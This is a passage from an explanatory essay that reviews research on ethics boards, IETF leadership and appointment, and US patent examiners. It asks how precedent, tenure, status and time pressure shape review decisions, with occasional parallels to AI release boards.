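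Boards seldom refuse protocols. The National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations* summarises a 1984 study of one teaching hospital, whose IRB considered 168 new protocols in a year and refused none. It deferred 13 and later approved nine of them, and the researchers dropped the other four. Boards have more influence through the changes they ask for. In a survey of 61 institutions in the mid-1970s, boards asked for changes or more information on half of all projects. Most changes concerned the consent form, yet the revised forms were on average no more readable or complete than the originals. The number of changes a board demands is therefore a poor measure of how well it protects people.

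IRBs also have a narrower task than release boards. Under the Common Rule, they must weigh the risks of the research itself and leave out the possible long-range effects of applying its findings. An IRB reviewing an AI experiment would consider the risks to volunteers, but not what the resulting system might later do to everyone else, which is most of what a release board has to judge.

### Boards that follow their own past decisions

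The sociologist Laura Stark observed and recorded three IRBs for a year and interviewed the chairs of many more. *Behind Closed Doors* (Stark, 2011) reports that members settled new cases by comparing them with cases their own board had already decided, which she calls local precedents, and rarely worked from the general wording of the regulations. The three boards may not be typical. Stark told Inside Higher Ed that six others had turned her down before she approached chairs who had seemed keen to help with research on IRBs.

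An invented example shows how local precedents work. Two boards each review their first plan to interview teenagers about drug use. At one, a paediatrician worries that the questions will cause distress and persuades the others to require a parent's consent. At the other, a social worker argues that asking the parents would expose the teenagers, and the board waives parental consent. When the next such study arrives, members of each board remember the first one and decide the same way, and after ten more studies each board's record is perfectly consistent. Then a project planned for both universities goes to both boards, and one requires parental consent while the other considers asking for it harmful.

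Suppose that any board with no precedent to follow has a 70% chance of requiring parental consent. If boards decided every case afresh, any two decisions would match with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, whether they came from the same board or from different ones. If each board instead repeats its first decision, its own decisions always match, while those of two different boards still match 58% of the time. In this model, precedent makes disagreements between boards permanent but no more frequent.

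Precedent also concentrates mistakes in fewer boards. If requiring consent is the right answer, boards get 30% of cases wrong with or without precedent, but with precedent three boards in ten get every such case wrong, instead of the errors being spread across all the boards. A company usually has one release board, and that board could repeat a mistaken first decision about a new kind of hazard at every release until somebody questions it.

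Real boards disagree a great deal. Stark presented 18 of them with a hypothetical study of whether employers screen out ex-convicts according to race, and got very different responses. In 1982, Goldman and Katz sent three protocols to IRBs at 32 universities, 22 of which took part. Each protocol had serious ethical problems, a flawed scientific design and an incomplete consent form. The boards reached different judgements, and a substantial number approved the flawed designs. Most objected to the consent forms, but they picked out different faults. The chair of one participating board replied that judging scientific design was not an IRB's job, so some boards may have approved the designs because they thought the flaws were outside their remit, not because they missed them.

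Neither test traced a board's answer to its earlier cases, so precedent is only one possible cause. Survey researchers have tended to blame uneven staffing, time and training. Stark accepts that resources matter but thinks precedent is also a cause. Her evidence for precedent comes from listening to how members argued.

Those arguments nearly always ended in agreement. The most striking dissent Stark saw was an abstention, and the teaching hospital's board was unanimous in 97% of cases. Stark believes that members' initial disagreements and eventual consensus are both real, and that the outcome depends largely on whom they accept as the expert. If so, a member who is persuasive when the board first considers a new kind of case could influence its decisions long after leaving.

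In a talk summarised in the National Academies' *Multisite and Multidisciplinary Studies*, Stark pointed out that board members who want to apply a precedent must rely on memory. She said that boards with low turnover are therefore likely to develop inertia and look for a narrower set of problems, while boards with high turnover are likely to decide similar cases inconsistently. This is the most direct statement about length of service in the IRB literature. It is plausible, but it is Stark's judgement, and she did not report comparing the decisions of boards with different turnover.

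She suggested keeping a searchable store of past decisions, so that new members could look up what the board did before they joined and long-serving members could see how other boards had handled a similar case. Sunnybrook Health Sciences Centre in Toronto built one for its own staff, and the University of Otago hosts a public one in New Zealand. She also suggested having researchers from the applicant's own discipline do the review, since they are less likely to use an unsuitable precedent. She warned that personal politics could then influence decisions.

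US regulators now require most federally funded studies that run at several sites to use a single IRB, although Green reported from a 2022 workshop that many institutions were still struggling with the logistics. A single board removes disagreement between sites by applying one set of precedents to all of them. That is fairer to researchers, but if a precedent is wrong, it applies at every site, with no second board to review the same protocol and reach a different answer.

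### What is known about the members

Abbott and Grady's 2011 systematic review covered 43 studies of US boards. Most described how boards differ in structure, procedure and decisions, and few tried to measure how well boards protect people. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* (Tumilty, Young and colleagues, 2025) searched worldwide for studies of members' expertise, selection and training, and found 38. It concluded that there is little research on membership or its effect on decisions. Neither review reports a study that compares members' years of service with the quality of their decisions.

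Evidence is missing partly because there is no agreed definition of a good decision. In *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness*, Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues (2015) examined 198 articles on ethics review and noted that the field had no accepted criteria for evaluating it. Records are another obstacle, because the Common Rule requires boards to list members' degrees, experience and ties to the institution, but not the dates they joined. Minutes must give the number of votes for and against, but not who cast them. Even with complete files, a researcher could often study only the board as a whole. Most votes are unanimous, so recording who voted which way would add little unless members had written down their views before the discussion.

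The quality of review can be measured, however, at least roughly. In the 1990s a US government committee investigating radiation experiments took 125 protocols that federal agencies had approved and funded, and had at least two people reassess each one. They gave 14% a score of 4 or 5 on a scale where 5 meant serious ethical concerns, and all of those studies involved more than minimal risk. This gives a rough estimate of false approvals, although the second reviewers could be wrong too. It doesn't measure false rejections, because the sample included only approved studies. Repeating the exercise with data on when board members joined could begin to test how length of service affects the quality of review.

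Evidence on boards' expertise comes mainly from surveys and interviews. Of the 38 studies that Tumilty and colleagues found, 19 were surveys and 13 used interviews. Only a minority reported that boards lacked the range of expertise they needed in general, but many more found gaps in unfamiliar or complex fields such as data science and neuroscience. Board members may overrate their own boards. In the 1970s survey, 28% of biomedical members and 21% of behavioural and social science members thought that their board at least sometimes made judgements it was not qualified to make. Among the researchers whose work the boards reviewed, the figures were 43% and 49%. Those researchers may have been annoyed by the changes they had to make, so the truth could lie anywhere between the two groups' answers.

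Outsiders seem to have less influence than the rules intend. Tumilty and colleagues report that non-scientists and unaffiliated members concentrate on the consent form and rely heavily on the scientists for the rest of the protocol. Several studies found that scientists and doctors dominate the discussion. In one comparison, non-scientist IRB members saw themselves as lacking expertise, while members of community advisory boards saw themselves as experts on their own communities. These boards advise researchers on a community's concerns but cannot approve or refuse a study.

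Critics have pointed to outside members who are hardly outsiders, such as retired doctors and scientists in lay seats and unaffiliated members with close connections to the university. Nicholls, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *A Cross Sectional Survey of Recruitment Practices, Supports, and Perceived Roles*, found that boards had trouble defining the lay and unaffiliated roles and did little to recruit or support the people who fill them.

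A genuine outsider can still change a decision. The teaching hospital's board deferred protocols partly because lay members worried about protection. In another study, healthy people rated the risks of typical research higher than federal regulations would class them. Outsiders may notice dangers that professionals have stopped seeing, or they may only use a stricter cut-off. On a release board, an outside member who depends on company staff to interpret the test results would probably be in the same position as the non-scientist who comments only on the consent form.

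Financial ties are common among IRB members. Campbell and colleagues surveyed members at US academic medical centres in 2006 and found that 36% had had at least one relationship with industry in the previous year. The survey could not show whether those members approved more than they should have. The Common Rule handles such ties case by case, excluding the conflicted member from the review. Indiana University's *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Membership* (2018) goes further. It bars people from voting on any protocol if they own equity in the institution or are responsible for its business development. Most AI companies could not apply that rule to their own staff, many of whom hold shares.

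A whole board can also have a financial interest. Study sponsors pay commercial IRBs for their reviews and want their research to start quickly, which is why Stark prefers non-profit boards. Her argument is about incentives, and she did not compare the decisions of the two kinds of board.

Ethics boards also depend on what applicants tell them. Under the *UK Research Ethics Committee (REC) Policy Document* (2026), committees do not investigate whether the information in an application is true. Years of experience may help a member notice that something is missing, but the member still cannot see a result that the applicant has left out.

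### Technologies a board has not met before

Bruce Gordon, who chairs the IRBs at the University of Nebraska Medical Center, says boards are more conservative when a technology such as AI, whole-genome sequencing or animal-to-human transplants first appears, because they do not yet understand the risks (Kusterbeck, 2026, *Research Ethics Boards/IRBs May Have Gaps in Expertise*). They ask for extra precautions, such as more monitoring. Once they are comfortable with the technology, these precautions may turn out to be unnecessary and to delay its benefits.

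On this account, boards wrongly reject more proposals at first, or impose more burdensome conditions, and then learn. But a safe record under extra monitoring doesn't show that the monitoring was unnecessary, because the monitoring may be why nothing went wrong. Before relaxing it, the board would need to know whether it ever caught anything and what would have happened without it.

Gordon also gave an example of precedent working well. When Ebola broke out in West Africa, and again during the pandemic, his board thought that emergency research needed a new process and created a rapid-response IRB. Members then realised that the work was not fundamentally different from reviewing research on critically ill patients, which they already knew how to do. An experienced board could see that resemblance more easily than a new board, but a false resemblance feels just as convincing to its members.

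Boards can fill gaps in their knowledge by calling in consultants. Gordon points out that a board with an expert on every possible topic would be impractically large. Tumilty and colleagues found that outside experts helped when boards used them, but that little is known about how often boards do. Gordon thinks small boards are at a disadvantage, since one that reviews ten protocols a year may not know whom to ask. Knowing when to ask for help and whom to ask may be one of the more useful things a long-serving member brings.

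All this is one chair's experience, and he gave no figures for how many AI studies his boards had approved, changed or refused. Tumilty and colleagues ran their search in February 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, so their review does not cover how boards have handled AI research since then. Evidence on how IRBs handled AI research in 2025 and 2026 remains anecdotal.

### Term rules, and whether anyone has tested them

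The Common Rule sets no limit on how long a member may serve, and universities' own rules vary widely. Abilene Christian University's *Institutional Review Board Membership Policy* (2013) caps consecutive service, while Indiana and the University of Nebraska Medical Center allow members to stay indefinitely. The Health Research Authority's *Managing REC members recruitment and appointment policy* (2026) sets a usual limit on service for the committees that review health and social care research in England. Some British universities set stricter limits for their own committees, as in the University of Westminster's *UREC terms of reference* and Bournemouth University's *Research Ethics Panel Terms of Reference*.

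| Institution | Length of term | Limit on service |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene Christian University | 5 years | 10 consecutive years, then 3 years off |
| Indiana University | Up to 3 years | None |
| University of Nebraska Medical Center | 3 years | None |
| Health Research Authority | Up to 5 years | Usually 10 years on one committee |
| University of Westminster | Up to 3 years | Two terms |
| Bournemouth University | 3 to 5 years | 5 years in one role, with a possible extra year |

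The institutions without term limits control membership in other ways. Indiana evaluates its members every year on attendance, the quality and timeliness of their reviews, contributions at meetings and grasp of the regulations, and considers the results at reappointment. At Nebraska, the chairs and vice-chairs decide whether to offer members another term, and a chair must have at least four years of IRB experience. Both systems can remove a poor reviewer sooner than a ten-year cap would. They also give existing leaders a say over who stays, which could favour members who agree with those leaders.

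To preserve continuity, Abilene Christian usually considers no more than a fifth of the board's seats for renewal or replacement in any year, and the chair may assign a senior member to guide each newcomer through the first year. The mentor presumably passes on the board's precedents along with its procedures, so a cap on service may change the membership faster than it changes how the board decides. The director of the university's research office automatically serves as chair.

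The British limit is flexible. The Health Research Authority can extend a second term when a committee is short of members, needs a member's expertise or has recently gained many new members. Someone who reaches ten years may transfer to another committee and start again. If Stark is right that precedents belong to a particular board, a transfer keeps the person's experience in the system while separating them from the decisions they helped to make.

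The limit probably affects few people. England has about 900 volunteer members on 64 committees, and a fifth of them leave each year. If the chance of leaving did not depend on length of service, about 11% (0.8¹⁰) would reach ten years. The true share could be higher if newer members are more likely to leave.

No published study appears to have tested any of these rules. The Health Research Authority gives no evidence in its policy for choosing ten years over six or fifteen, and the universities give none for their choices. A researcher could test the rules by repeating Goldman and Katz's experiment, sending protocols with known flaws to boards with and without term limits, although universities that adopt limits may differ in other ways. Testing the same boards shortly before and after a limit takes effect would be more informative, because members would leave on a fixed date, not because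 they were frustrated or unpopular.

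## The Internet Engineering Task Force: long-serving leaders who can block a standard

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the technical rules, or protocols, that let computers from different makers exchange data over the internet. Its leaders can stop a proposed standard, much as an ethics board can stop a study, but IETF leaders vote by name and publish their reasons. A committee whose members are picked at random appoints these leaders, which gives researchers a rare chance to test whether a committee's membership affects whom it appoints.

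### How a draft becomes a standard

Anyone can propose a protocol by posting an Internet-Draft, which expires after six months unless revised. Working groups, each devoted to one topic, do most of the technical work by email and at three large meetings a year. When a group's chair judges that a solid majority supports a draft, the chair sends it to the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which asks the whole IETF for comments and then votes. Approved documents join a numbered series called RFCs. *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* (McQuistin, Karan and colleagues, 2021) found that the average time from first draft to publication rose from 469 days in 2001 to 1,170 in 2020.

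The steering group consists mainly of area directors. Each helps run a broad technical area, such as routing or security, oversees several working groups in it, and can start or close groups.

Under the IESG's voting rules (2025), a standard needs at least one "Yes", and two-thirds of the directors without a conflict of interest must vote "Yes" or "No Objection". With 14 directors voting, that means ten. A single "Discuss" vote blocks the document until the director who cast it is satisfied or the IESG overrides it. The director must explain the problem in writing. The IETF's *Handling Ballot Positions* (2022) says a Discuss is "not a death knell", and often the director only wants a particular change.

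A director can vote "No Objection" without having read the draft, for example because the subject is outside their expertise and they trust their colleagues. A standard could therefore pass with one director who endorses it and nine who take it on trust. The power to block is valuable when so few people may have examined a document closely, because a director who spots a danger doesn't have to persuade a majority who know less about the subject. That power also lets one mistaken director hold up years of work.

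Since late 2008, the IESG has limited a single director's power to block a document. A document that returns to a second meeting with only one Discuss against it passes if it otherwise has enough votes, unless another director writes that they support the objection. In practice, one director can delay a standard, but holding it up for longer takes two. If the directors are still deadlocked, the chair can order a final vote, for which every director must read the document. Three "No" votes defeat it.

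The IESG almost never uses these procedures. An IETF record of votes since 2015 lists only one document that needed a procedure other than the normal ballot. The IESG used the lone-objector rule for it in November 2017. Perhaps most objections are sound and authors fix the problem. Authors may also give in to objections they think are wrong because arguing takes months, or lone directors may back down before their colleagues can overrule them. Counting overrides isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

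### A lottery among insiders

*IAB, IESG, IETF Trust, and IETF LLC Selection, Confirmation, and Recall Process* (Kucherawy, Hinden and Livingood, 2020) sets out how the IETF appoints directors. Each year, a nominating committee of ten voting members fills the open posts. A non-voting chair draws those members at random from a numbered list of volunteers, after publishing the list and announcing which future random numbers will decide the draw. In July 2026, the chair used four public lotteries, including the US Powerball and EuroMillions (Mishra, *NomCom 2026-2027 Volunteer Selection Process*, 2026). Anyone can repeat the calculation, so the chair can't secretly favour particular volunteers.

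Sitting directors can't volunteer for the committee, and no more than two members may work for the same employer. In the 2026 draw, an engineer at Huawei was drawn eleventh, but Huawei already had two people on the committee, so the engineers drawn twelfth and thirteenth got seats instead.

The committee interviews candidates and proposes one for each post. The Internet Architecture Board (IAB), a separate group that advises on the internet's long-term technical direction, then confirms or rejects the proposed directors. Directors serve staggered two-year terms, with about half of the posts coming up each year. The committee for 2026–27 has seven director posts to fill.

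Directors can be reappointed any number of times. Under the rules, the committee should choose "either its incumbent or a superior candidate", which gives the sitting director an advantage, since an equally good challenger should lose. The committee may consider length of service, but each year's members decide how to weigh continuity against turnover.

The lottery prevents any faction from picking the committee, but it draws only from people who are already deeply involved. According to BTW Media's *The NomCom lottery and the insider pool*, volunteers qualify if they regularly attend meetings, have recently held office in a working group, or have authored at least two RFCs. Sitting leaders do not vote, but they influence the committee by sending liaisons to its meetings and commenting on candidates. The ten voters change every year, but they may hear much of the same advice, because leaders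 also pass on what Kucherawy and colleagues call "oral tradition", including the advice that experience as a working group chair is useful preparation for a director.

Experience also helps people become chairs. Baron and Kanevskaia (2021), in *Competition for Leadership Positions in Standards Development Organizations*, studied 310,685 attendance records from the IETF and 3GPP, which sets standards for mobile phone networks. At both bodies, a person's own experience and expertise mattered most in becoming a chair. Working for a leading company also helped at the IETF, where people formally take part as individuals, but not at 3GPP, where they openly represent their employers. Telling reviewers to set aside their employers' interests may therefore be less effective than intended.

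### Does it matter who does the choosing?

*Representation is Not Sufficient for Selecting Gender Diversity* (Baron, Ganglmair and colleagues, 2021) uses the lottery to test whether committees with more women appoint more women. This is very hard to test without a random draw, because an organisation that puts more women on its committees may also be more willing to promote women for other reasons.

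Chance alone makes the number of women vary considerably between committees. If 10% of the volunteers are women, a committee of ten will have no women about 35% of the time, one about 39% and two or more about 26%. The real committees had between zero and two. Baron and colleagues compared the 209 people these committees appointed as directors or IAB members from 2005 to 2020, adjusting for the share of women among each year's volunteers.

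Over the whole period, each additional woman on the committee was associated with a 3.9 percentage point rise in the share of appointments that went to women, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The researchers then split the period at 2012, around when the IETF began to pay much more attention to diversity. The table gives the effect of one additional woman in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

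| Analysis | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Split at 2012 (preferred) | −6.2 (1.9) | +11.9 (2.4) |
| Split at 2013 | −2.4 (2.1) | +9.9 (3.5) |
| Split at 2012, leaving out 2014 | −6.2 (1.9) | +11.6 (2.9) |

The researchers left out 2014 in one analysis because that year's chair had changed how the committee drew up its shortlists. They also controlled for each participant's publications, emails, meetings and past offices to check whether the supply of well-qualified women had improved. The reversal remained in both analyses.

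Baron and colleagues conclude that putting more women among the selectors helped only once the organisation's culture supported it. In 2013 the IETF set up a mailing list on diversity and adopted an anti-harassment policy, and the proportion of its emails containing the word "diversity" reached a record 1%. The lottery can't test this explanation because it randomised the number of women on each committee but not the date at which the culture changed, so anything else that changed around 2012 could also be responsible. The harmful effect in the earlier period also becomes statistically insignificant if the split is moved by one year. There were 209 appointments but only 16 draws, seven before 2012 and nine after.

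The later result is more robust, and it supports the idea that selectors' backgrounds can change who gets a post, but it is not a finding about tenure. The same lottery also varies how many veterans sit on the committee, and a researcher could count them using the IETF's attendance records. However, no published study appears to have tested whether veteran selectors choose veteran leaders.

Past leaders were more likely to be appointed, even though all the selectors are replaced every year. Having previously been a director or IAB member raised a participant's chance of appointment in a given year by 0.58 percentage points, after allowing for publications, emails, meetings and experience as a chair. The average chance was about 0.07%. Some of this gap exists because most participants never seek a post.

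### Who gets attention

Power at the IETF also depends on whose ideas people notice long before a director votes. *The Web We Weave* (Khare, Karan and colleagues, 2022) found that the most active 10% of participants send 43.75% of the emails, although influence has become less centralised over time. It also studied which drafts working groups adopt, using the text of participants' messages and their positions in the network of emails and co-authors. Adoption matters because working groups' drafts are much more likely to be published than individuals' drafts (47% compared with 7% in the early 2000s).

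A link between influence and adoption is hard to interpret, though. Influential people may get their drafts adopted because others defer to them, or they may have become influential by writing good drafts.

Email traffic has the same problem. Barnes, Karan and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal Network Analysis of Email Communication Patterns in a Long Standing Hierarchy*, analysed 989,911 email interactions among 23,741 people. Messages went up the hierarchy more than down, and people in senior posts started a disproportionate share of discussions. Working group chairs accounted for a growing share of the activity, while the directors' share stayed steady. People who had been in contact with active chairs tended to be more active later, which the researchers take as a sign that chairs encourage others to take part. But people who were already active may have been more likely to be in contact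 with active chairs. The researchers didn't analyse the content of the messages, so their results don't show whether an email to a director was a challenge, a request for approval or a question about a deadline.

*What's in a (Missing) Name?* (Simcoe and Waguespack, 2009) separates the effect of an author's name from the effect of the work's quality. The IETF announces each new draft by email. From 2000 to 2003, the clerical staff who typed these announcements sometimes replaced authors' names with "et al." when they were busy, usually just before a meeting. Readers then had to open the draft to see the full list of names on its front page.

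The researchers counted an author as high-status if they had ever chaired a working group. They couldn't simply compare chairs' drafts with and without names, because drafts submitted in the rush before a meeting might be worse or get less attention anyway. So they measured how much publication rates fell when the staff hid the names of ordinary authors, and subtracted that from the fall when the staff hid a chair's name. Their simplest estimates for drafts from individuals imply these publication rates:

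| Authors | Names shown | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| No working group chair | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| At least one chair | 15.5% | 3.9% |
| Chair's advantage (percentage points) | 10.0 | 3.4 |

Hiding the name removed 6.6 of the 10 points, or about two-thirds of the chair's advantage. The published version, *Status, Quality, and Attention* (Simcoe and Waguespack, 2011), reports a reduction of up to three-quarters.

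These large effects come from a small number of drafts. The staff hid a chair's name on only 127 individual drafts, and about five of those (3.9%) reached publication. If hiding a chair's name had mattered no more than hiding anyone else's, about 13 would have, so the main result depends on a difference of roughly eight documents. Simcoe and Waguespack found a similar effect when they measured status by an author's past RFCs, which makes a fluke less likely. When they included both measures, the effect of past RFCs remained but the effect of being a chair disappeared, so readers may have been responding more to a publication record than to a title.

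Chairs' names seem to have helped drafts by attracting attention. When the announcement showed a chair's name, people discussed the draft on more mailing lists, and authors can use such discussion to improve a draft. Hiding a chair's name made no difference for drafts that a working group had already adopted, because those drafts were going to get a careful reading whoever wrote them.

The danger for a release board is that some warnings never reach it. If staff send far more reports of odd model behaviour than anyone can read, a senior researcher's report is likely to be read and a new recruit's may not be, even if every board member would have treated the two equally. Requiring every report in some category to be read would make the author's standing matter less.

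Paying more attention to well-known authors may still be sensible when time is short. Simcoe and Waguespack compared how often later work cited the published drafts. Chairs' drafts got more citations than others from other RFCs and about as many from patents, while the results for academic papers were inconclusive. If reviewers had let weak drafts through because of a famous name, chairs' drafts should have been cited less. The researchers tentatively conclude that a chair's name was a reasonable guide to quality. However, citations reflect whether people found a document useful, and engineers can cite a protocol for years before anyone notices a flaw in it.

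### Do experienced directors catch more flaws?

None of these studies counts design flaws. McQuistin and colleagues come closest to measuring how standards turned out, by examining which RFCs people went on to use. RFCs that built on existing work and had clearly defined requirements were more likely to be used, but a widely used protocol can still be insecure.

Transport Layer Security (TLS), which encrypts most web traffic, was one such protocol. The IETF approved three versions, in 1999, 2006 and 2008. In 2009, engineers at PhoneFactor, a company that made login software, found that an attacker could open a connection to a server, send some text, and then attach a victim's connection to it. The server would treat the attacker's text as the start of the victim's session. The weakness was in the design, so even software that followed the standard was exposed. The IETF published a fix in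 2010. Reviewers had missed the problem in all three versions, and approving each version may have made the next look safer. But one failure isn't enough to tell whether longer-serving directors were more likely to miss it than newer ones, or how many other flaws directors caught before publication.

The IETF is an unusually good place to study how length of service affects reviewers' decisions. All the directors can vote on the same draft, so a researcher could compare veterans and newcomers on identical cases, which is impossible in most organisations. The text of each Discuss is public, and specialists who didn't know who wrote it could judge whether it identified a real flaw. Later corrections to the published standard would provide a rough count of the flaws that all the directors missed. The researcher would have to allow for each director's field, since a security director ought to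 find more security problems, and for "No Objection" votes from directors who hadn't read the draft. No published study appears to have done this.

*Analysing Internet Standards Data*, a working draft by Perkins, Castro and colleagues (2026), describes the obstacles to studying directors. Older records are patchy, and researchers often have to reconstruct who held which post and when. Company names need cleaning, since the IETF's database contains 282 versions of "Huawei". Perkins and colleagues also consider it inappropriate to publish data about specific individuals without their consent, so a study would have to report results for groups of directors.

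A harder problem is that the records leave out informal conversations, trust and institutional memory. A long-serving director who knows the authors might settle a security problem with them over lunch before the vote, while a newcomer who noticed the same problem would have to file a Discuss. The public record would show only the newcomer catching it.

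## Patent examiners and factory inspectors: tenure measured decision by decision

Patent examiners rule on many applications, mostly alone, and factory inspectors report on many plants. Every decision has a name and a date on it, so researchers can match thousands of them to the reviewer's length of service. Offices also assign much of this work by rule or by who is free, which makes it less likely that veterans get easier cases. Researchers can often check a decision against later events, such as another country's patent office judging the same invention or a manufacturer recalling a faulty product.

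### Eighteen hours per application

A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights to an invention for a limited time. An examiner at the US Patent and Trademark Office searches earlier patents and publications, called the prior art, to check that the invention is new and not obvious. If the examiner finds a problem, the applicant usually narrows the claims or argues against the objection. A mistaken approval lets someone charge for an idea that others already had.

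Lemley and Sampat (2012), in *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes*, report that an application can take three or four years, but the examiner spends only about 18 hours on it. The patent office measures examiners' output in "counts". Examiners earn one for the first written decision and another when they grant the patent or the applicant gives up, but none for searching for prior art.

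The patent office expects examiners to earn more counts per hour as they are promoted. In one example, an examiner of data-processing inventions had 45.1 hours to earn two counts at pay grade 7 and 30% less time, 31.6 hours, at grade 12. A senior colleague checks a new examiner's work, but after four to six years most examiners can sign off on their own. Long-serving examiners therefore have more experience, less time per count and less supervision, so a simple comparison with newcomers can't separate the effects of the three.

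### Experienced examiners grant more patents

Lemley and Sampat followed nearly 10,000 applications filed in January 2001 until June 2008. They used staff directories to work out how long each of the 2,797 examiners had served, and compared examiners within the same technical unit. Their estimates imply these averages:

| Examiner's service | Applications granted | Grants made without any rejection first | Earlier patents the examiner cited per grant |
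|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 years | 66% | 11% | 6.6 |
| 2–4 years | 72% | 17% | 6.2 |
| 5–7 years | 77% | 22% | 5.6 |
| 8 years or more | 78% | 24% | 4.8 |

Lemley and Sampat doubt that veterans' higher grant rate comes from skill at finding the patentable part of an application and negotiating the applicant down to it. Veterans were also more likely to grant a patent at the first reply, before any negotiation. Lemley and Sampat take veterans' shorter citation lists as a sign that they search less. However, an expert who immediately recognised a good application would also grant it at the first reply and cite little, so these figures alone can't show which explanation is right.

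Easier cases probably don't explain the gap. Around two dozen current and former examiners and supervisors told the researchers that most supervisors assigned applications by the last digit of the serial number, while a minority gave the oldest waiting application to whoever had just finished one. Veterans' applications were also about as long as newcomers'. Departures don't explain the gap either, because examiners who would leave by the end of 2006 had almost exactly the same grant rate as colleagues with similar service who stayed.

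The most useful check is a comparison with the European Patent Office, which received 2,731 of the same applications. Of those it granted, the newest US examiners approved 89% and the longest-serving 92%, a difference that could easily be chance. Of those it rejected, the newest approved 54% and the longest-serving 65%. Lemley and Sampat are reluctant to treat the European decisions as correct, because critics accuse that office of being lax too. But if those decisions are roughly right, the longest-serving examiners wrongly approved applications more often than the newest did, without wrongly rejecting detectably fewer.

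The European comparison fits a change in veterans' leniency with no change in their skill at telling good applications from bad. In the noisy-signal model from the first section, a looser cut-off can let through many more bad applications but only a few more good ones, because new examiners already approve most of the good ones. If veterans had exactly the newcomers' skill and loosened their cut-off until they approved 65% of the applications that Europe rejected, they would approve about 94% of those that Europe granted. The actual figure is 92%, a difference well within the margin of error. The comparison gives no sign that eight years of practice had made examiners more accurate.

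*Are All Patent Examiners Equal?* (Cockburn, Kortum and Stern, 2003) found no evidence that an examiner's experience affected whether the federal appeals court for patent cases later ruled a patent invalid. Court rulings are a weaker test, though, because only patents that somebody thinks are worth fighting over reach that court, so a difference among ordinary patents might not show up in its rulings.

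In 2001, more than 60% of the examiners of computer inventions had less than a year's service, compared with under 20% in mechanics and chemistry, and computing had the lowest grant rate of any industry. Lemley and Sampat suggest that the rate was low at least partly because a fast-growing field needs new examiners, and new examiners reject more applications. Someone who saw only the grant rate might have concluded that the office was suspicious of new technology.

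### Learning or lack of time?

Lemley and Sampat compared different examiners at a single point in time, so they could not separate the effect of experience from that of a shrinking time allowance. Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, looked at pay grade as well as years of service. They summarise the result in *Patent Office Cohorts* (2016), where they say that experience did not lead examiners to grant more patents, but pay grade helped explain their grant rates. They conclude that examiners have too little time, which biases them towards approval.

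Lack of time leads to approval because the burden of proof is on the examiner. Examiners must grant a patent unless the application fails a legal requirement, so one who runs out of time before finding an earlier patent that would disqualify it has no grounds for refusal. A grant also closes the case and earns the second count, whereas after a rejection the examiner has to deal with the applicant's reply and wait for the case to end. If examiners had to reject applications unless they could show the invention was new, lack of time would lead to false rejections instead.

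This account fits the earlier figures well. The grant rate was already higher among examiners with two to four years' service, and fewer than 10% of them could sign off alone, so losing supervision can't be the whole cause. Shorter searches would also produce fewer citations.

Lemley and Sampat also suggested that veterans may lose touch with their field and mistake old ideas for new ones. This is the closest parallel in the patent research to the worry that long-serving reviewers will miss a novel risk. If this were the main reason veterans grant more patents, grant rates should rise with service even among examiners on the same pay grade, but Frakes and Wasserman found no such rise. Grant rates should also keep rising late in a career, but in the table they barely change after the fifth year. Out-of-date knowledge could still matter in a few fast-moving fields without showing up in the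 average.

Examiners do learn on the job, partly from one another. In a separate study, Frakes and Wasserman found that peers influenced an examiner's decisions at least as much as the supervisor's style did. Some of this influence seemed to come from shared knowledge, including tips about particular prior art. Such learning can improve a search, but it can also spread a group's habits to new examiners.

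### Habits from the year of hiring

People may also keep the standards that were in place when they started, which management researchers call imprinting. New recruits are unsure what the job requires, so they copy what they see around them, and the habits persist after conditions change.

The patent office is well suited to studying imprinting because its attitude to approval changed several times. In the 1990s it said its primary mission was to help customers get patents, and by 1996 it had halved the staff who checked examiners' work. In 2003 and 2004 it more than doubled the number of staff whose main job was to do these checks, and it required second reviews of more grants. The head of the examiners' union said examiners became afraid to approve anything. In 2009 a new director changed course again, telling staff that "Patent quality does not equal rejection."

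Frakes and Wasserman obtained personnel records through freedom-of-information requests and matched them to about 1.4 million applications the patent office had finished with by July 2012. Examiners hired in 1993 granted 84% of their cases, and those hired in 2007 granted 48%. Most of that gap had other causes. For example, the 2007 recruits worked only in stricter years and had lower pay grades. After they adjusted for the year of the decision, length of service, pay grade, technology and how long the examiner eventually stayed, Frakes and Wasserman still found a gap of about 11 percentage points.

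Frakes and Wasserman grouped examiners into bands by years of service and treated everyone in a band as equally experienced. They needed this assumption to separate the effect of hiring year from the effects of length of service and year of decision. It let them compare examiners in the same band who were hired at different times but judged applications in the same year. If behaviour changes within a band, the method may attribute some of that change to hiring year.

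The timing supports imprinting. Just as the stricter regime came in, examiners recruited in 2003 had a grant rate about five percentage points below that of 2002 recruits, and the rate for 2004 recruits was another 1.5 points lower. Older examiners became stricter at the same time, but the 1993 group still had a higher grant rate than the newcomers in every year, so early habits slowed adaptation but did not prevent it.

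However, imprinting can't explain the experience gap that Lemley and Sampat found in 2001. Hiring year had roughly the same effect on everyone recruited between 1993 and 2001, yet within that group examiners with five years' service granted more patents than new ones. Promotion and lack of time explain that gap better, while imprinting matters when comparing people hired under different regimes. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that hiring year accounts for only about a fifth of the lasting differences between individual examiners.

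In 2006 the patent office hired 1,218 examiners and gave about half of them eight months of formal training instead of the usual two weeks. The office was in a strict period, so Frakes and Wasserman expected longer training to make examiners stricter. Those who received it had a grant rate 2.3 percentage points lower over the following years. This is consistent with the office passing on its attitudes, but longer training might also make examiners better at finding valid reasons to reject. Long training during a permissive period would distinguish the two explanations, since approvals should rise if examiners absorb the office's attitudes and fall if they get better at finding reasons to reject.

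The office might also have hired different kinds of people in different years. If it got more capable recruits in bad times, grant rates might have followed the unemployment rate, but Frakes and Wasserman point out that they did not. They add that everyone hired in 2006 came from the same labour market, which is not quite right because the office chose who got the long training by technical field, and computer specialists and food scientists have different job prospects. The researchers adjusted for technology, which solves much of this problem but perhaps not all.

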